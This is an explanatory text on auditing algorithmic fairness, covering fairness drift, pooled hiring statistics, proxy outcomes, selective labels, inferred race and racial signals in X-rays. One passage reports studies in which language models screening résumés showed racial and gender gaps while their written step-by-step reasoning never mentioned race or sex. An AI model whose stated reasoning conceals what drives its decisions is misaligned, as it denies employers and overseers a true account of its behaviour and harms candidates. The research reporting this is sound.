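The population a model is used on can also change while the model stays in one place. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 operations to predict who would die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days, then checked the models every quarter until 2023. During that time, the share of operations on women rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the rate of return to hospital fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. The gaps in model performance between Black and white patients and between women and men also changed, which the researchers call *fairness drift*.

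Davis and colleagues also tested updating the model as a remedy, recalibrating it whenever its predictions became less accurate for the whole population. When gaps were drifting, the updates closed some and widened others.

Updating a model can harm a group. Suppose a model comes to overestimate men's risk by 2 percentage points but is still right about women. Men have about 91% of the operations, so the model overestimates risk by 1.8 points on average. Subtracting 1.8 points from everyone's predicted risk nearly corrects the estimates for men but makes those for women 1.8 points too low. The average error is now zero, so someone who monitors only the whole population would think the problem was solved.

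Even retraining a model may not remove disparities between groups. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* reports a test on US veterans of a model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining made the model more accurate overall, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients and for patients with other severe illnesses.

Property tax is a clearer case, because the model's output stays fixed while the world changes. Cook County, Illinois, estimates what each home is worth and taxes its owner accordingly. The tax is fair, in one sense, if the ratio of estimated value to sale price is the same for cheap and expensive homes. For years the ratio was higher for cheap homes, so their owners paid too much. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied what happened when the county introduced a machine learning model in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs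 in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

In Chicago, the new model removed about half of the unfairness, though the size of the effect is uncertain because Liu had only three areas to compare. The model made no detectable difference in the suburbs. The old estimates were already fairly accurate in the northern suburbs. In the southern suburbs they had been as unfair as Chicago's, but changes in the housing market had removed some of the unfairness before the model was introduced.

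Suppose the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The ratios of valuation to price are 1.2 and 0.9. If the cheap home's price then rises to $120,000 and the expensive home's price stays the same, the ratios become 1.0 and 0.9, and most of the unfairness disappears even though no one has changed an estimate. In the southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. In 2023, prices stalled where they had been rising fastest, so the new model's estimates for those neighbourhoods were too high.

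An auditor who looked only at Chicago would have judged the model a success, while one who looked only at the southern suburbs would have judged it useless. Either auditor would have attributed to the model results that were caused by the market.

### How pooled results hide gaps in single jobs

A company that sells one screening system to many employers can report a single fairness figure for all of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined what such a figure leaves out. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications that software from the company pymetrics had screened for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022.

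Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then recommends applicants who resemble the employees. A person is unlikely to consider applicants the model doesn't recommend.

Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, the group with the highest rate. The impact ratio is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results.

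Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. They could test 772 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants, which they defined as an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. They found it in 17.6% of them, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. The positions that remained after the correction received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.3% of positions.

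Pooling can hide such gaps in several ways. The simplest is dilution, when many positions without gaps outnumber a few with large ones. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. A pooled figure can even pass when every job fails, as in this invented example.

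| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 540 / 900 = 60% | 400 / 500 = 80% | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 30 / 100 = 30% | 200 / 500 = 40% | 0.75 |
| Both jobs together | 570 / 1,000 = 57% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 0.95 |

The pooled ratio looks good because most Black applicants applied for the job where the software recommends more people. Berkeley's admissions figures showed the reverse, an overall gap that most departments did not have. In both cases, the pooled figure mixes how an institution treats applicants with where those applicants choose to apply.

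US guidelines on employee selection call for measuring adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore consider a pooled analysis an improper, or at least incomplete, reading of the guidelines. This seems right, because the guidelines are meant to identify discrimination by an employer, and a bank that rejects Black applicants for a finance job can hardly defend itself by citing another company's hiring for warehouse jobs. New York City's law on hiring software is less clear. It requires a bias audit, but the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example seems to merge all the data, so a vendor could pass with a figure that doesn't describe any of its clients.

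The study also suggests that a model that is fair during development may not stay fair in use. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model before release. Outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the training process guarded against adverse impact. Perhaps later applicants differed from the people the company had used to check its models, but the study could not test this.

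The study is also limited because only about 40% of applicants gave their race, and game-based screening may differ from software that reads résumés. The researchers had no independent measure of who was qualified, so they could not tell whether an employer had a lawful justification for a gap. Stanford HAI's summary overstates the findings by saying that these tools increase racial bias, because there is no record of how human recruiters would have treated the same people.

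Even a test of every position would miss the harm of repeated rejection. Someone whose games the models score poorly may be turned away by one employer after another, although each employer's figures look acceptable. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would be about 3%.

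### Language models in realistic hiring tasks

The instructions a language model receives in a test can differ from those it receives in real use by only a few sentences. Many researchers have given models pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and found little bias, at least when they also told the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests, then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They kept the warnings against bias in all versions.

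In the simple version, the four open models tested showed gaps in interview rates of less than about two percentage points. With details about Meta added, the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points between Black and white candidates. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over four warnings against bias, and reached 15 with some single warnings. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

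The effects of combinations were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason step by step, the gap caused by Meta's details disappeared, but it returned when they were also told to select only the top 10%. In the cases the researchers checked, the written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so an employer reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

One possible reason for these changes is that a name can only change the decision for candidates near the cut-off. Suppose a model adds two points out of 100 for a certain name. If 1% of candidates fall short by less than two points, the name changes 1% of decisions. If stricter instructions move the cut-off so that 10% of candidates fall short by less than two points, the same preference changes 10% of decisions. A simple test could therefore find almost no bias in a model that already has the preference. This would explain the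 effect of demanding the top 10% better than the effect of a company's name.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from real applications, with names and other personal details removed. Candidates counted as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, depending on the model, and fell below 0.8 for eight of the nine models. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian, 69% of white, 66% of Black and 59% of Native American candidates, whereas Karvonen and Marks had found that it favoured Black candidates over white ones.

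These results are compatible. A paired test measures how changing the name on a résumé affects the decision, while Anzenberg and colleagues compared selection rates across groups of people whose résumés differed. A model may prefer a Black candidate to an identical white one and still select Black applicants at a lower rate, for instance if it gives weight to kinds of experience that fewer of them have had the chance to gain. The second study cannot show whether that weight is justified, because it does not adjust for qualifications. The researchers also work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did best in the comparison, with a lowest ratio of 0.96.

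The preference for women has also appeared in a test using Japanese résumés. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models instructions in Japanese and 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each with either a man's or a woman's name. On a scale from 1 to 10, the models scored the same résumé 0.16 points higher on average with a woman's name. The effect was clear for four of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in any of these studies. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's sex had no meaningful effect overall, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the difference.

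A simple name test may therefore predict the direction of a bias better than its size. In every version Karvonen and Marks tried, the direction stayed the same while the size varied from almost nothing to 15 points. But the direction may not be stable either. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT's screening followed the gendered language of job descriptions. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested here, so the exact figures are less useful than the warning that passing a benchmark is weak evidence that a model will be fair under a different prompt.

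Karvonen and Marks did find one remedy that carried over to realistic tests. Using short invented scenarios, they calculated how a model's internal numbers differed, on average, between texts about Black and white people and between texts about men and women. While the model read real résumés, they moved those numbers to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps in the realistic tests to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than one. An employer could do this only with access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell the use of their models do not usually provide.

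### Testing at the place and time of use

Someone who wants to know whether a model is fair at a particular hospital has to test it there, with the hospital's own threshold and patients. An employer should test each job separately, and anyone using a language model should test it with the full instructions it will receive in practice. All of them have to repeat the tests, because the population, the model or the instructions may change.

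*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that read ultrasound scans in pregnancy. Only 27 used data from a hospital that had not supplied training data, and only 11 checked fairness between groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant gaps in accuracy of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 studies set a limit in advance on how large a gap would be acceptable.

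According to Liu, laws in New York City, the European Union and Colorado do not require a new audit when the population changes. New York City requires a yearly audit of hiring software. The European Union requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a system, and asks providers to monitor performance without specifying what should trigger a review. Colorado's 2024 law required yearly assessments, but its 2026 replacement drops them. Liu proposes that auditors of property valuations should act when the prices of cheap and expensive homes begin to rise at different rates. A hospital could similarly retest its model when it buys a new scanner or starts to serve a different district.

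Continuous monitoring would also catch changes that nobody expected. *KAISEN* (2026) tracks gaps between groups of patients using CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that adds up small excesses over time. Suppose a hospital accepts a gap of three points and wants an alarm when the total excess passes five. If the gap is four, five, four and six points in successive quarters, the excesses are one, two, one and three, so the total reaches seven in the fourth quarter and triggers the alarm. A lower alarm level would detect problems sooner but cause more false alarms. *KAISEN* presents this as a first attempt, well short of a validated clinical tool. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends formal statistical tests that can detect a decline in a small group of patients even when average performance is steady.

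Local testing is difficult mainly because there are too few cases. In the veterans' study, the first test of the model that predicted deaths used about 34,000 operations. Few of the patients were women and few patients died, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap in true positive rates between women and men ran from 22 points in the men's favour to 21 points in the women's. A single hospital would have fewer cases and so an even wider interval. Several hospitals could combine their results, but if their patients or scanners differ, the combined figure may hide a gap at one of them, just as the hiring company's pooled figures did.

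## Do the recorded data stand for what fairness is about?

Even a fairness test done at the right place and time can mislead if the records describe the wrong thing. The recorded outcome or group may be a *proxy*, a variable that stands in for something unrecorded, as a hospital bill does for illness or a surname for race. If a proxy is less accurate for one group than for another, it can create, hide or reverse a gap between them.

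### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, software helps to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a leading product of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

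The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how this affected selection by simulating the replacement of white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

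The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for need. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients may have found it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, trusted doctors less, or received different treatment. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost.

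An auditor who tested the algorithm against the outcome it was built to predict would have passed it.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that a given score meant roughly the same cost for both groups, so the algorithm was close to calibrated. Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem, because the bias came from the difference between cost and need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to report who chose a system's objective and explain why each proxy represents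 the underlying goal.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the same patients, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
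| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, but the Black share nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the 46.5% figure to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it comes from the swapping simulation, which used the illnesses patients turned out to have. No model can predict those illnesses perfectly, so 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the predicted outcome would achieve.

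The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses will be missing from the records, and the true gap in health will be larger than the measured one. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on diagnosis, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

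### Arrests as a record of crime

Courts have a similar problem, since COMPAS and other risk tools predict arrests rather than crimes. Jacobs and Wallach warn that checking such a tool against others based on arrests can give a false sense of security, because they all share this weakness.

Suppose a risk tool treats two groups of 1,000 people identically. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the tool marks 300 of them as high risk. It also marks 120 of the 600 who do not reoffend as high risk. Police arrest all of the reoffenders in group A but only half of the reoffenders in group B, regardless of what the tool predicted.

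| | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, judged by arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 300 / 400 = 75% | 300 / 400 = 75% | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 120 / 600 = 20% | 120 / 600 = 20% | 270 / 800 = 34% |
| Positive predictive value | 300 / 420 = 71% | 300 / 420 = 71% | 150 / 420 = 36% |

Judged by arrests, the tool looks much harsher on group B. The auditor counts 150 people in that group as false positives because the police never caught them, even though the tool marked them correctly. The true positive rate is still right, but only because the police were equally likely to miss people the tool had marked and people it had not.

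A developer who trusted these records might raise the threshold for group B until its measured false positive rate was also 20%. Suppose the tool then marked 240 of the reoffenders in B and 40 of the others. The measured rate would be (120 + 40) / 800, or 20%. But the true rate would be 40 / 600, or 7%, so the change would have made a fair tool lenient towards group B.

Real arrest records can overstate or understate a racial group's share of offending. For drug and traffic offences, which police actively look for, racial minorities tend to face a higher risk of arrest. Police have less discretion over violent crimes, so many researchers test risk tools against arrests for violence, which they consider a nearly unbiased record. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents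 in 16 US states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was 17 percentage points for robbery but only two for rape.

Much of the gap came from differences between places. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, arrest rates for Black and white offenders were similar, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5% of those by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

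If these figures are right, a tool tested against arrests for assault may understate reoffending by Black people relative to white people, while a tool tested against drug arrests may overstate it. But the figures cover only crimes that police knew about, and some forces may not have reported incidents that led to no arrest.

### Loans that nobody granted

Sometimes the outcome is missing. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, where a label is a recorded outcome.

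Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality among accepted applicants does not guarantee equality among all applicants. An auditor who compares only the people whose outcomes are known may therefore miss inequality among applicants as a whole. Such a comparison is useless for true positive rates, because the rate is always 100% among people the bank has accepted.

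Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups. It accepts 800 from group A, of whom 720 repay, and 400 from group B, of whom 360 repay. In both groups, 90% of borrowers repay, but the true positive rates depend on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|
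| Unknown, so anywhere from 0% to 100% | 78% to 100% | 38% to 100% |
| Between 40% and 60% in each group | 86% to 90% | 50% to 60% |

Without information about refused applicants, the auditor cannot tell which group the bank treated better. If other lenders' records narrowed the share to between 40% and 60%, the auditor could tell that the bank missed far more good borrowers in group B.

Another approach is to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out how errors in these predictions distort a comparison. For the share of each group that would repay,

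measured gap = true gap + (r × e in group B) − (r × e in group A)

Here the gap is B's share minus A's, r is the share of a group that the bank refuses, and e is the average error in the predictions for refused people. The bank refuses 60% of B and 20% of A. If e is −10 percentage points in both groups, meaning the predictions are too low, the measured gap changes by 0.6 × (−10) − 0.2 × (−10), or −4 points. The same error in both groups therefore makes B look four points worse relative to A than it is.

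To guarantee a true gap of at most five points, Valdrighi and colleagues require the measured gap and this distortion to each be at most 2.5 points. They estimate the errors for refused applicants from accepted applicants with similar features. This works only if the bank has accepted some similar applicants, so while the algorithm learns, it encourages the bank to approve a wider range of people. In partly simulated settings, the algorithm did about as well as one given every outcome.

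An auditor can reach some conclusions without predicting the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) provide a test of whether a yes-or-no rule could be the best available under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

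If the current rule passes that test, the auditor needs an assumption to go further. A common one is that people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay whether or not the bank accepted them. Liu and colleagues show that this assumption is enough to determine the best possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. But it can be false if loan officers relied on something they did not record, such as their impression of an applicant in an interview. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply either method to real data.

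The surest way to avoid selective labels is to make some decisions at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers for research. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used these audits to show that people with higher incomes were more likely to understate their tax, even though the IRS audited the lowest earners as often as the highest. Ordinary audits would not show this reliably because the IRS chooses them partly by risk. A bank could similarly lend to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, but a court should not release defendants it considers dangerous at random.

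### Inferring race from names and addresses

An auditor may also lack a record of the protected attribute. The IRS, for example, does not collect data on taxpayers' race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless compares the audit rates of Black and non-Black taxpayers, using 148 million tax returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits.

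They started by estimating the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

odds of being Black = starting odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common a name or address is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. About 12% of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 0.12 / 0.88, or 0.136. Suppose a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname four times as common and the neighbourhood three times as common. The odds become 0.136 × 2 × 4 × 3, or about 3.3, which means a 77% probability that the taxpayer is Black. The formula assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, but the estimates still matched self-reported race fairly well in a check against voter records.

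Even perfectly accurate probabilities of each taxpayer's race do not determine the racial gap in audit rates. Suppose one neighbourhood of 1,000 taxpayers is 80% Black and another is 20% Black, and the IRS audits 2.6% of the first and 1.4% of the second. At least two explanations fit these figures.

| What audits depend on | Audit rate for Black taxpayers | Audit rate for other taxpayers | True gap |
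|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 3.00% | 1.00% | 2.00 points |
| Neighbourhood alone | 2.36% | 1.64% | 0.72 points |

One way to estimate the gap is to count each taxpayer partly as Black and partly as non-Black, in proportion to the probabilities. This gives 0.72 points, which is correct if audits depend on neighbourhood alone but much too low if they depend on race alone. Another way is to draw a straight line through the two neighbourhoods' audit rates and extend it to places that are 0% and 100% Black. This gives 2.00 points, which is correct if audits depend on race alone but too high if they depend on neighbourhood alone.

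Elzayn and colleagues proved that the true gap lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. The first is that Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is that, within each race, taxpayers with a higher estimated probability face more audits. They matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both conditions held overall.

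### The racial gap in US tax audits

By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The two estimates put the audit rate for Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for others. Because there were so many returns, the confidence interval for the lower estimate of the gap ran only from 0.81 to 0.82 points. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing taxpayers' race, and more returns would not have reduced it.

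The bounds are less reliable for some groups. The researchers could not confirm that one of the conditions held for people who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for workers on low and middle incomes. In North Carolina, the true gap for this group was slightly above the supposed upper bound.

Most of the national gap came from differences among people who claimed the EITC. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically and does not use race, so Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate selecting claimants for different kinds of error. Targeting wrongly claimed credits, as the main IRS programme does, selected Black claimants at a higher rate than others. Targeting the largest total underpayment selected them at a lower rate, because the people who underpaid most were disproportionately non-Black and had hidden business income.

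As in the health study, changing the outcome the software predicted changed whom it selected, although neither system used race. Looking for total underpayment would also uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more. Researchers can also use inferred race to study who gains from tax rules. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) applies another method to the deduction for mortgage interest, which may favour groups with high rates of home ownership.

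### Who decides which group a person belongs to

Even when race is recorded, someone has chosen the categories and assigned people to them. Obermeyer and colleagues counted patients as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also gave another race. Elzayn and colleagues used the categories in their data on names, which put Hispanic and multiracial people in the non-Black group. Someone who identifies as both Black and white would therefore be counted as Black in the health study but non-Black in the tax study.

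The studies also relied on different people to report race. In the health study, patients reported their own race. The tax study's estimates drew on census data, in which one member of a household may answer for the others. In the arrest study, police recorded the offender's race, and when they had not caught the offender, they may have had only a victim's description.

Such choices can change the size of a gap. The police records in the arrest study mostly classify Hispanic people as white. Suppose one in five of the offenders recorded as white were Hispanic, and police made an arrest in 40% of their cases. The arrest rate for the other white offenders would have to be 60% to produce the overall figure of 56%. The gap between them and Black offenders would then be 18 points instead of 14.

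Jacobs (2021) argues in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that deciding who belongs in which category is a governance decision, even when it looks like a technical detail. For instance, if a company records only two sexes, it cannot audit how its model treats nonbinary people.

The best definition of a group depends on the kind of unfairness an auditor suspects. If police officers may be treating people differently on sight, the auditor needs to know what race the officers think people are. If the concern is unequal schooling, people's own accounts of their background are probably more useful. An auditor who is unsure can repeat the analysis with each definition and report whether the conclusion changes.

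### When imperfect records can settle a question

A defender of statistical audits can reply that no records are perfect, and that an auditor can still work out how wrong they would have to be to change the verdict. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. In the example of the risk tool, police arrested 200 people in group B, including 150 of the 420 whom the tool had marked as high risk. Let q be the share of B's reoffenders whom police arrest, and suppose they miss the rest at random. The true false positive rate in B is then

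(420 − 150 / q) ÷ (1,000 − 200 / q)

If surveys of crime victims suggested that police arrest at least 75% of reoffenders in group B, B's false positive rate would be at least 30%. That is above group A's 20%, so the auditor could conclude that the tool was harsher on B. If the surveys only narrowed the share arrested to between 40% and 75%, B's rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, and the auditor could not tell which group the tool treated more harshly.

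Bounds calculated without assumptions are often too wide to be useful. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the IRS audits 40 people in total, who could all be Black or all be non-Black. With 1,000 taxpayers in each group, the gap in audit rates could be as large as four percentage points in either direction. Elzayn and colleagues had the same problem with the real tax data. Without their extra conditions, the bounds did not show which group was audited more. They could reach a firm conclusion because they had voter records to check those conditions against. Many employers and hospitals have no comparable data.

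Whether bounds are narrow enough also depends on the question. Bounds of 2.9 and 4.7 on a ratio are narrow enough to rule out equality. But if the IRS changed its software and the true gap fell from 1.2 points to 1.0, the bounds before and after would probably overlap, so they could not prove that the gap had narrowed.

Sensitivity analysis also doesn't help if the auditor accepts the wrong outcome measure. Allowing for errors in the billing records would not have exposed the bias in the health algorithm, because finding it required a separate record of patients' health.

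## Can a model use group membership that people cannot see in the data?

Elzayn and colleagues set out to infer taxpayers' race from their first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. A model may pick up the same information from thousands of features that each look harmless, without anyone intending it. This is the redundant encoding that Dwork and colleagues warned about. An auditor who suspects redundant encoding has to check separately whether the data reveal group membership and whether the model's decisions depend on it.

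### How weak signals add up

Suppose a company records which of 1,000 websites each applicant has visited. For every site, 52% of group A and 48% of group B have visited it. The groups are the same size, and within each group, visiting one site is unrelated to visiting another. Someone who knows only whether an applicant visited one particular site can guess the applicant's group correctly 52% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

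The method from the tax study combines the sites. Each visit multiplies the odds that the applicant belongs to A by 52 / 48, and each site not visited divides them by the same number. A typical member of A has visited 520 sites and not the other 480. Most of the factors cancel, but 40 remain:

(52 / 48)^40 ≈ 25

The odds are therefore about 25 to 1 that this applicant belongs to A. Not everyone is typical, so some guesses will be wrong. The best rule is to guess A for anyone who has visited more than half the sites.

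| Number of sites recorded | Share of guesses that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Deleting 100 of the 1,000 sites would barely help, because the rule would still be right 88% of the time.

The calculation depends heavily on the signals being independent. If visits to any two sites had a correlation of just 0.01 within each group, the rule would be right only 65% of the time with 1,000 sites, and adding more sites would hardly improve its accuracy. Real features are correlated to varying degrees, so nobody can tell how much they reveal about group membership without testing the data.

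### Reading race from X-rays

In the best-known example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays taken in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta. They measured success by the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots true positive rates against false positive rates. Here, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score for "Black" to a randomly chosen X-ray from a Black patient than to a randomly chosen X-ray from a patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the website example, the AUC is 0.52 for one site and 0.96 for all 1,000 together.

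The models recognised race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Models also recognised race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81). Radiologists do no better than guessing, while models can recognise race even from a photograph of an X-ray on a screen, according to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* (Clunie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024).

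Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. They tried to predict race from characteristics that might differ between groups, and they damaged the images to find out where the signal was.

| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses alone | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
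| X-rays with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| X-rays with the apparently most informative regions covered | at least 0.67 |

No single region of the image accounted for the result. A model that received only one ninth of the image usually did almost as well as one that received all of it, and removing any one ninth made little difference. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the models still performed well on images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. However, a model trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. Disease may have contributed more than the other tests suggest, or balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from.

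### Where the signal comes from

Nobody has fully explained the signal, but later studies have found parts of it. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels had each shade of grey in each of 298,827 X-rays and discarded the pixels' positions. A model given only these counts could still distinguish Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77. This closely resembles the website example, since hardly anyone would expect the number of pixels in one shade of grey to reveal a patient's race.

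Some of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite William Lotter's finding that technical settings, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, are major contributors to the signal. Staff usually send the beam from back to front through patients who can stand, and from front to back through those too ill to stand. If one racial group is more often X-rayed in bed, the direction of the beam is a clue to race.

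Shen, Zhang and colleagues (*RadDiff*, 2026) trained a model to recognise race and selected the X-rays that it was most confident came from White or Asian patients. They then used a second AI system to describe how the two sets differed. Its descriptions were mostly about medical devices and how common abnormalities were. One was that more of the White patients had implanted ports for injections. But in tests with known answers, this system's top description was correct only about half the time. Even if a description is correct, the first model may not have relied on that difference to recognise race.

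Age and sex account for some of the signal too. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tested a model from Stanford on patients in Boston. Its AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was about 0.93 when sex was not skewed between the groups. It fell to 0.87 when all the White patients were women and all the others men, and a similar test with age gave 0.85. Most of the model's ability remained even under the most extreme skew, so these figures don't support the paper's suggestion that features such as age and sex may be the main basis for predicting race.

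### Whether a model uses what it encodes

A model that can learn to recognise race may not use race when it diagnoses disease. The experiments by Gichoya and colleagues therefore could not establish their conclusion that models "appear to make use of this capability" when they diagnose patients.

A neural network first converts an image into a list of numbers, and its last layer then computes a weighted sum of them for each disease. To find out whether the list contains racial information, researchers often use a *probe*. They replace the last layer, leave the other layers unchanged, and train the new layer to predict race. If the new layer can predict race, the list contains racial information, but the original last layer may not have used it.

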